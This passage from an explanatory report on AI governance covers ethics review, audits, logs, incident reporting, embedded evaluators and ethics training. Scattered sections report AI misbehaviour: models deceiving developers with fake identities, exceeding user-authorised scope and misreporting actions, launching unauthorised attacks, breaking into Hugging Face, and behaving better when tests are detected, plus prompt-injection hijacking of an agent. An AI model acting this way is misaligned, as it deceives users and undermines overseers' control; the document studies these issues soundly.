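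NeurIPS soon went beyond asking for a statement at submission and began to consider ethics when deciding whether to accept papers. In 2021 it adopted ethics guidelines, accepted several papers on condition that the authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. The leading conferences now use a mix of impact or ethics statements, author checklists, and ethics flags, which reviewers raise by ticking a box.

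Nishi and colleagues studied what happens after a reviewer flags a paper. They used ICLR, another leading conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions they found 2,498 with a flag, and 1,857 of these had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of the 1,857 papers, checked the candidates by hand and identified 446. They then compared each later version with the original submission to see whether the authors had changed the part of the research that the reviewer objected to.

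In 217 of the 446 cases the authors had made no visible change related to the objection. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people, adding safety tests or obtaining consent.

Nishi and colleagues read 25 of the review histories in full and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the next conference appoints new reviewers, who may never learn of that concern. One author told the researchers that reviewing was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change research, though only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview.

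The 17% figure could understate or overstate the effect of flagging. Some flags may have been mistaken, in which case the authors were right to leave the research alone. The 446 would not include authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, or who satisfied reviewers and got their papers accepted. But some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The figure is closer to Stanford's results than it first appears, since only a quarter of Stanford's interviewees could name a concrete change. Stanford has a clear advantage in timing, because by the time a conference reviewer objects to a dataset, the authors have collected it and run most of their experiments.

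### Review inside companies

Companies make most of the decisions about which AI systems reach the public, and their reviewers can work on a product while it is still being developed. Since 2019, Microsoft's sensitive-uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of these recent cases involved AI agents, other systems that operate a computer, or autonomous features in office software. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. In the same year, the company also did almost 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features.

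Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage a user's calendar, went through a sensitive-uses review. The reviewers and Microsoft's in-house attack testers identified several risks, including the risk that malicious text in a web page or document could hijack the agent. The developers tested for these risks and added safeguards. The agent must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June.

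The case suggests that a review can shape a product, but Microsoft chose which cases to describe. The number of submissions indicates the reviewers' workload but not how often they prevail over a product team. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy certain applications. Outsiders would need a regular count of refusals, with reasons, to judge how strict the review is.

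On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorised and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

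This was a safety review based on tests, and the problem was clear without an ethics committee. But the review enforced principles that appear in most AI ethics documents, such as honesty and avoiding harm, by turning them into measurements that a model could fail.

It is less clear how far the refusal went. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* called it a delay. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions while working on the faults, so it stopped one release but continued the line of development. It had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On the day OpenAI shelved the successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect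 that it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it described as real. Comparing a new model with its predecessor can stop things getting worse, but it gives little evidence of whether the predecessor was good enough.

OpenAI's leaders and directors hold the formal power to stop a release. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the advisory group.

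### What gives a review force

The four designs differ in what sets a review off, who decides, what they can stop and what the public can learn.

| Review | Trigger | Who decides | What a refusal stops | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Grant application | Funding institute, on a faculty panel's advice | One source of funding | Combined results and a few anonymous cases |
| ICLR | A reviewer ticks a box | The conference | Publication at that conference | Submissions and reviews |
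| Microsoft | Risk to rights, safety or life opportunities | The company | Release or deployment | Totals and selected cases |
| OpenAI | Risks of its most capable models | Leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Release | Company statements |

Voluntary review mainly reaches people who already care about ethics, so Bernstein and colleagues made theirs a condition of funding. ICLR's trigger for ethics review is weaker than it looks because it depends on one reviewer noticing a problem, and flags don't carry over to the next conference. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit, so that an independent reviewer can check whether the concern remains. A law can make review harder to avoid, as China's 2026 rules on ethics committees do.

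Reviewers also need influence that lasts as long as the problem. ICLR's reviewers can help get a paper rejected, but they have no influence after that, and many authors then drop their concessions. Stanford's panel has more time to use its influence because researchers want the money and have not yet started work. Its procedures also provide for reviewing projects again each year, when grant holders report to the institute. A researcher who refuses the panel's conditions can still seek funding elsewhere. No one can get around a company's refusal to release its own product in this way, provided its leaders support the refusal.

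*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praises OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it, because it has a financial interest in having the best model on the market. Jackson wants a regulatory framework that would allow governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Outsiders, however, know less about a system than the people who built it. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses this gap in knowledge to argue for accountability within industry, through codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers, at a time when legislators were reluctant to act. An outside committee with no right to inspect the model could miss important problems. Outsiders with access to a company's systems would avoid both the conflict of interest and the lack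 of knowledge, as long as the company could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

Academic reviewers have a milder version of the same problem, because they may be judging colleagues. To protect working relationships, Stanford's panellists write their first comments anonymously, and a chair handles any further discussion.

Published reasons let outsiders check whether reviews change the work. Nishi and colleagues could calculate that 83% of resubmissions left the criticised research unchanged only because ICLR publishes its reviews. Nobody outside Microsoft or OpenAI can do the same calculation for their products. Published reasons also build up the kind of precedent that Mittelstadt found in medicine but not in AI. Several Stanford researchers asked for worked examples and a list of issues from past projects, and new panellists already learn from earlier proposals and the responses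 to them. But ICLR's results show that publication alone has little effect on authors, so somebody has to read the reasons and be able to act on them.

No study has compared these features by assigning them at random, so their relative importance is uncertain. ICLR offers the best clue because it combines open reviews with real power over publication, yet changes little of the research it rejects. This suggests that timing and lasting power are the features most worth adding there.

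### The charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means displaying an ethics process to look responsible while carrying on as before. Some of the evidence on ethics review fits this description. Authors at ICLR make concessions and withdraw them once they no longer need the reviewer's vote. Stanford's panel approved every project, including the stress sensor. Hagendorff suspects that companies adopt ethics guidelines to discourage legislation. They could set up review committees for the same reason, and a committee looks more serious than a list of principles.

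A panel that approves every project may still be doing its job, because it will have less reason to reject projects it has improved. The tutoring researchers, for example, had accepted specific tests by the time the panel cleared them. A better sign of a genuine review process is whether the organisation ever gives up something it wanted because of a review. The GPT-6.1 Astra case meets that test fairly well. OpenAI gave up a planned release the day before its annual developer event, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers the cynical view that the company was advertising the power of its models, and responds that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

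One costly refusal shows that a review can restrain a company, but not that it usually does. Hagendorff's point about legislation also applies to sincere reviews, because a company could honestly decide to withhold a dangerous model and its lobbyists could then cite the decision as evidence that no law is needed. Making the review compulsory would not necessarily prevent ethics-washing either. Bernstein and colleagues cite research finding that internal compliance structures do not necessarily lead to more ethical behaviour and can become window dressing. They also valued being free to change their process without a regulator's permission.

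The charge therefore fairly describes some reviews, but it is a poor argument against having them. It is a good reason to distrust any review that keeps its conditions and refusals secret.

### The charge of delay

Other critics say that review slows useful work and adds little. The burden at Stanford was modest. The panel cleared 25 of the 35 seed projects after a single round of comments, and none of the interviewees wanted a shorter statement. One engineer said a team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology. However, nearly all the interviewees said they would not have had time for a more demanding process.

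Bureaucracy can easily make a review more demanding without making it more useful. Stanford's panel once asked a sea-level researcher how the team would share its findings with indigenous communities near the ice. The researcher explained that sea level would not necessarily change more for communities near an ice sheet. The panel accepted this explanation, but a rigid form might have required a plan anyway.

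Delays at AI companies involve far more money, but some have been short. After its models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring, and it held back some larger training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI launched the model less than four weeks later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. These were security decisions more than ethics reviews, but they give an idea of what caution costs. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost more, and its purpose was to avoid giving the public a model that was more deceptive than the last one.

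The objection to delay is stronger when only one company waits. Its rivals can take its customers, and the public may use a less careful company's model instead. This is a reason to apply the same review to every company. Delay can also harm people who would have benefited from a system, and reviewers who look only for risks may overlook that harm. Stanford's panel is supposed to weigh risks against benefits, but one medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide whether the positives outweighed the negatives.

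Bernstein and colleagues and Nishi and colleagues both want reviewers involved early, because changing a plan is easier than collecting a dataset again or abandoning a finished model. But early reviewers have less to examine. A panel that reads a proposal for a hiring tool can ask how the team will test it on older applicants, but cannot know how the tool will treat them once employers use it.

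## Monitoring after release: audits, logs and incident reports

Reviewers approve a system based on tests that cover far fewer cases than it will meet in public use. Suppose a company tests its system on 1,000 cases and finds no harm. The true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would get through 1,000 independent cases without a failure about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 harms.

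If n test uses cause no harm, the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm per use is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If each use causes harm with probability p, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. To lower the limit to one harm per million uses, a company would need three million test cases, all harmless.

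The limit is looser for people whom the tests rarely covered. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases involved applicants over 60, finding no harm in those cases is compatible with a harm rate of almost 14% in that group. The rule also assumes that test cases resemble real ones, which may become less true after release. Recruiters who bought a hiring tool to rank engineers may start using it for nurses. Applicants may start writing their résumés with chatbots. The provider may replace the underlying language model, and the tests by Gao and colleagues suggest that this can even reverse the direction of a bias.

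Medical researchers use the term "fairness drift" for changes over time that make a system work worse for some groups than for others. In *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 documents on health-care AI, 20 of which dealt with continuous monitoring, and recommend such monitoring to catch fairness drift. The review did not grade the quality of the studies it covered, so it is better evidence of what specialists advise than of how well monitoring works.

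### Logs

A log is a system's record of its own operation. A hiring tool's log could hold, for each applicant, the date, the model version, the résumé, the score, the cut-off and the name of any recruiter who overrode the ranking. An auditor, or later a court, could use those entries to reconstruct a decision.

Auditing an AI system depends heavily on its logs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. This requires documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The paper distinguishes auditability from explainability, which is people's ability to understand how the system reaches its decisions. An auditor can test a large neural network that scores résumés even though nobody can fully explain how it does so. If the log preserves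 the inputs and identifies the model version, the auditor can run the same résumés again with the names changed and compare the scores.

Usually only the provider and the deployer see the logs, so they decide what triggers a response. An employer could have its software calculate selection rates every month and alert a manager when the ratio between two groups' rates falls below 0.80. The software would need data on applicants' race and sex, which a log of scores does not contain by itself. Without such an alert, the logs may go unread until someone complains.

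The entries may also be too poor to use. Verma and colleagues report that developers in a fast-moving industry, who often work on several projects at once, tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional. The rules on what they must record are vaguer than in health care, and regulators enforce them less strictly. As a result, an employer may know that its hiring tool rejected an applicant in March but not which version of the model was in use.

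A company with good logs still has reasons to keep them private, because they may contain personal data. Close inspection of a model can also expose trade secrets. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The technique expresses a calculation as a function C with public input x, secret input w and public output y. The company proves that it knows a w for which C(x, w) = y, and the auditor can verify the proof without learning w.

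In the hiring example, w could be the model's parameters, x an applicant's résumé and y the score. If the company had also deposited a cryptographic fingerprint of the model that the auditor examined, the proof could show that this model, not a replacement, produced the score. It would not show that the model was fair, and Scaramuzza and colleagues leave the judgement about compliance to the auditor. They consider full proofs suitable for audits on demand. For a continuous stream of decisions, other researchers have proposed methods that need less computation because they check a random sample.

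### Audits

A log records what happened, and an audit compares what happened with a standard. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) describe several kinds of audit in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*. A functionality audit examines the reasons behind decisions, such as why a tool ranked one nurse above another. A code audit examines the source code, and an impact audit measures the effects of the system's outputs, such as the selection rates of different groups. They recommend combining these methods because most serious errors come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. If a programmer correctly implemented an instruction to find people who resemble last year's hires, a code audit alone might find nothing wrong.

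An ethics-based audit can use any coherent and justifiable set of principles as its standard, including one the organisation wrote itself. This makes the method flexible, but a company can also pass an audit against an undemanding list. Mökander and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit gives managers no guidance on how to act on its results.

A company's own auditors can usually see more of its code, data and staff than outsiders can. But companies rarely publish internal audits, and Verma and colleagues note that the public does not regard them as independent. External auditors struggle to get access, as Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) found when they interviewed 35 audit practitioners from 24 organisations for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. One interviewee from a civil-society group said that companies usually admit only people willing to praise the technology. Others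 complained that online platforms had sharply raised the price of access to their data, or that auditors had to reveal their purpose before getting access, which gives platforms a chance to prepare.

Some auditors therefore collected their own evidence, for example with programs that visit a website under invented user profiles and record what it shows them. These programs often break when the website changes. One journalist still preferred this approach and warned that inside access "can actually be a trap", because the company controls what visitors see. Outside auditors learn less about how a system works but do not depend on the company's goodwill.

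Ojewale and colleagues also catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI, mostly in 2022. Nearly half helped auditors identify or manage standards, and about three in ten measured how a system performed. Only two helped auditors communicate their results, and about a dozen helped people act on harms that an audit had found. Practitioners still struggled to decide what they were auditing for, despite the abundance of standards. An earlier survey of 152 practitioners, which the study cites, found that only 7% used a standardised framework for their audits as a whole. The interviewees were nearly all in North America and Europe, and the researchers recruited them largely through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of obstacles auditors faced than of how common each one was.

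### New York City's audit law

New York City has written into law what a bias audit must measure. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

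The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations of the two. To calculate it, the auditor divides a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose the provider from the earlier example has retrained its hiring tool, and the tool now screens another thousand applicants.

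| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 200 | 88 | 44% | 1.00 |
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.91 |
| White women | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.91 |
| Black women | 200 | 48 | 24% | 0.55 |

The tool selects 34% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.85. It selects 33.6% of women and 41.6% of men, a ratio of 0.81. Both ratios are above the four-fifths threshold. The tool's low selection rate for Black women appears only when race and sex are combined.

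Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer that posts a result of 0.55 has met its duty to audit and publish, although the figure may help someone bring a discrimination claim. The audit has an effect only if an applicant, a journalist or an official reads the summary and acts on it.

Many employers may never have to post one, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The employer is the first to judge whether its tool fits that description. If its recruiters treat the score as one of several equally important factors, it can conclude that the law does not apply without telling anyone.

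This discretion makes non-compliance hard to see. If an employer's website has no audit, a visitor cannot tell whether the employer has no hiring tool, uses one that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. If investigators checked 100 employers and found audits at five, the compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 100, to 100%, if it covered only those five. To narrow that range, they would have to find out how each employer uses its tool, and most of that information is inside the company.

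Published audits may also give too favourable a picture. An employer with a ratio of 0.55 has more reason than one with 0.95 to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, or to stop using the tool before the results become public. Stopping might protect applicants, but deciding that the law doesn't apply would leave a biased tool in use. Several of the practitioners whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted to make companies disclose the AI systems they use, including model versions, expected uses and past audit results. A public register of these disclosures would let outsiders identify employers that use a hiring tool but have posted no audit, and ask them why.

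### Incident reports

Auditors find the harms they decide to measure, while incident reports can also reveal harms that nobody anticipated. Incident reports also draw on the large number of people who use a system after release. If a system causes 3,000 harms in a million uses, and only one victim in a hundred reports it, the developer receives 30 reports of a problem that 1,000 tests might have missed.

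The AI Incident Database collects incident reports publicly, and companies can also invite them. Twitter once used a bug-bounty platform, where outsiders report faults for rewards, to ask the public to look for problems in its image-cropping algorithm.

People can report an incident only if they notice the harm and connect it to an AI system. This is fairly easy when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. It is much harder for a rejected job applicant, who may not know that the employer used an AI hiring tool. Incident reports are therefore a poor way to detect discrimination that shows up only in statistics, and regular audits are most useful for finding it.

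Ojewale and colleagues write that public databases also often rely on second-hand accounts and may not examine causes in depth, although the creators of one such database dispute that description. The databases do not show how many people use each system, so fifty reports about one chatbot and five about another do not establish which is more dangerous. A database also cannot force developers to fix their systems. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider mandatory, standardised reporting by companies and government agencies, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents.

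A reporting duty still depends on companies recognising and disclosing their own failures. When Anthropic disclosed four cases of unauthorised access in 2026, outsiders could not easily check whether there had been others.

### Assessors inside AI companies

In the second half of 2026 two leading AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. Until then, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, third parties had mostly tested models from outside, before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes three weaknesses of that approach. Testing can come too late, since the Hugging Face incident arose long before OpenAI had a finished model for outsiders to test. Some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring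 software covers every internal use of a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. Apollo Research had an interest in the matter because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor, but the Hugging Face case supports its point about timing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, so an evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but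 it can require some redactions.

Two reports that METR published on 5 November give an idea of how such terms work in practice. Beginning in August, METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they conducted about fifteen interviews, and their total effort was equivalent to two and a half people working full time. They accepted no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

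In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is useful to have this disagreement in public, and a company assessing itself would have had little reason to publish it.

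Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to state whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence, as they would have had to trust Anthropic's without the review.

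OpenAI followed with four assessors, each with a defined task, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

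Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage staff who want to warn an outsider about their managers.

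OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee limited to speaking with listed colleagues would not have ordinary access. Apollo Research did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can at least judge how much weight to give its findings.

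The assessors' short terms are another weakness. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating serious concerns. A six-week project can find faults in OpenAI's current tests, but it cannot track later changes to a model. OpenAI's leaders and directors also still decide whether to stop a release, whatever the assessors find.

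### Checks that loosen in stages

An outside checker can have more immediate power when an AI system makes many small decisions. Suppose a state lets a company's AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

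During the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, whereas no assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI can stop a model's decisions before they take effect. The schedule also sets the amount of checking in advance, so the company does not have to renegotiate it after every disappointing result. However, prescriptions are far easier to check than AI research. A doctor can judge one acne prescription in minutes, while METR needed weeks to form an uncertain view of Anthropic's research.

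The rule of three shows how much the first two stages can establish. If the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of faulty ones could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 with no faults, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be alarming for a heart drug, so patient safety depends in large part on the short list of treatments.

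Small weekly samples can miss rare errors for weeks. If 1% of prescriptions were faulty and the physician checked 20 a week, the chance of seeing a faulty one in any given week would be only 18%. Over ten weeks the chance would rise to 87%, but by then many more patients would have received their creams. A physician who reads only the prescription may also miss a bad reaction that appears a week later, unless the patient reports it.

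## Ethics training for the people who build, buy and review AI

A physician who checks an AI system's prescriptions has to notice a faulty one, judge whether the fault matters and reject it. Ethics training for people who work with AI can aim to improve any of these abilities, and each needs its own measure. Researchers can test whether people notice problems by asking them to list the harms a system might cause. They can test judgement by giving people a difficult case and comparing their answers with those of experts. Action is harder to study because researchers need records of what people did at work after the course, such as whether a developer reported a bad test result. Vignettes like those in the ACM experiment measure something between judgement and action, because they record what people say they would do.

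What people need to learn also depends on their job, as the hiring tool illustrates.

| Audience | Noticing | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The tool selects few Black women in tests | Is the gap large enough to delay the launch? | Report the gap and fix the model |
| Buyers | The provider supplies no selection rates by group | Should the missing figures rule out the product? | Refuse to sign without them |
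| Users who oversee outputs | The shortlist has almost nobody over 50 | Do the job's requirements explain this? | Override the ranking |
| Review committee members | The proposal includes no tests on older applicants | Can the tests wait until after approval? | Make approval conditional on the tests |

A general lecture on fairness might help all four groups notice more problems, but it would not teach a purchasing manager what to put in a contract or a recruiter when to override a ranking.

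### Ethics teaching in business, science and medicine

Universities and employers taught ethics long before they worried about AI, with modest results. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pools 25 programmes and reports a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. A later meta-analysis of business ethics teaching by Medeiros, Watts and colleagues (2017), *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know*, found that professional, focused programmes built around workshops worked especially well, but that many evaluators had used measures with considerable problems. *Ethics Interventions*, a review of six meta-analyses published between 1990 and 2019, describes effects ranging from minimal to moderate and notes that the choice of evaluation method can change the result. For example, a course may look effective if the final test resembles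 the cases discussed in class, but an evaluator who checked the same students' conduct at work two years later might find no effect.

Evaluators seldom follow people for that long. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* covers 26 studies. Eleven had a control group, five described random assignment, and eight followed participants up months or years later. Only one had a control group, tests before and after the course, and a later follow-up. All but two examined courses for medical students or residents, so the studies offer little evidence about experienced staff.

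Ethics teaching can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that the intervention did not work as hypothesised and, if anything, seemed to encourage rationalisation. The paper also cites evidence that training in responsible research can make people overconfident about handling ethical problems. An overconfident developer might settle a fairness question that should have gone to a reviewer. The paper suggests that reforming research institutions may work better than reforming individuals.

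### Training the people who build AI

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. Awareness of AI ethics grew over that period, but more than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to work on it often lacked the necessary expertise or training.

Some of the mistakes they describe came from people who had noticed a problem but chose the wrong remedy. In one study, participants who were worried about sex bias removed or ignored the data on sex. That does not prevent bias, because a model can infer sex from other details, such as attendance at a women's college. It also makes the bias harder to measure, because the developer can no longer compare selection rates for men and women. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit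 without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

Law seems to influence what practitioners notice. European practitioners often said they had learned about these issues through the EU's data protection law, and privacy came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Deng and colleagues also report many calls to teach AI ethics in computing degrees and to provide mentoring at work. But interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two were controlled experiments, so the review is much better evidence of what practitioners lack than of which kind of training would help.

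A lack of motivation can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of courses. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training modules on responsible AI ("RAI"). Data scientists largely ignored them. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation, and a different team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

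The researchers then tried a different approach with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in the subject. They used a language model to write short stories about severe and surprising harms that a practitioner's own kind of system might cause. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the elevator traps the disabled employee who depends on it. People who read these vivid stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read more generic ones, and they found five times as many new categories of harm.

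This is a large effect on noticing, but Nahar and colleagues did not measure what participants later did with their products. Vivid stories could also draw attention to dramatic failures and away from dull ones, such as a selection ratio of 0.70. The result helps to explain why news scandals may not be enough. The researchers argue that frequent headlines about biased algorithms have desensitised practitioners who see no connection with their own work.

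Two other controlled studies tested AI literacy, meaning a general understanding of AI and its risks. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) evaluated an exercise in which people play the part of a language model while it learns. The 141 people who did the exercise rated their AI literacy at 55.22 on average, against 51.44 for the 133 in the control group. The difference is about 0.58 standard deviations, which means that if scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the first group would outscore a random member of the second about 66% of the time. Because participants rated themselves, the higher scores may partly reflect greater confidence rather than greater knowledge.

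*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) found smaller gains from interactive tutorials. Among people who used the language model tutorial, self-rated AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77. Self-rated ethical AI literacy rose significantly for only one topic, diversity (p = 0.03). Even that gain may be due to chance, because the study covered at least four topics and a standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. The tutorials seem to have made people feel better informed about AI in general, but not much better informed about its ethics.

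### Reviewers who lack expertise in AI

Members of research ethics committees may have decades of experience with drug trials but none with machine learning. In *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) write that members in Europe and elsewhere worry about this gap, and that a reviewer who misunderstands an AI project can overestimate its ethical problems as easily as underestimate them. A committee might then demand unnecessary safeguards or approve a project with a serious flaw. Earlier ethics courses offer little help. According to Aucouturier and Grinbaum, a 2017 review of ethics instruction in the sciences by Watts and colleagues listed 66 studies and 106 courses, none of which was specifically about AI in health care.

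They designed a three-hour session to fill the gap and ran it for committee members in France and South Africa. Beforehand, participants receive a glossary of twelve terms and a two-page checklist on matters such as data, bias, security and human oversight. The first hour is a lecture. In the second, groups review invented research projects, and in the third they compare their findings. One project would design drugs by using AI to predict how viruses mutate, but someone could use its data to make a weapon. Another would use AI to detect breast cancer across a network of hospitals, where doctors might come to rely on it and lose some of their skill.

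Participants first use the checklist to find the major issues, then decide which are serious and recommend what to do about them. The second step matters because a reviewer who ticks every box may wrongly conclude that the project is safe. Committee members also seem to struggle to judge seriousness. Many named hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, as the most serious concern. Aucouturier and Grinbaum consider that view out of date for the newest models. They may be too optimistic, because even a rare false statement about a drug dose can be dangerous. Either way, reviewers need regular refresher courses, and the pair's hope that their materials will last at least five years seems ambitious.

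Their evidence that the session works is qualitative feedback from participants, which cannot show whether anyone reviewed projects better afterwards. A stronger test would be to give trained and untrained reviewers the same proposal, with several planted faults, and count how many each group found. Randomised trials of this kind of teaching are feasible, as Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013) showed in *Building research capacity in Botswana*. Their trial covered general research ethics and involved university staff and current or prospective committee members. Everyone attended two seminars, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of online teaching. Because everyone received training, this design can show which kind of online teaching works better, but not how much the whole programme achieves.

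Aucouturier and Grinbaum do not expect training to be enough. They also want committees to include AI ethics specialists who stay in touch with project teams and check whether the teams follow the committee's recommendations.

### Why trained people may not act

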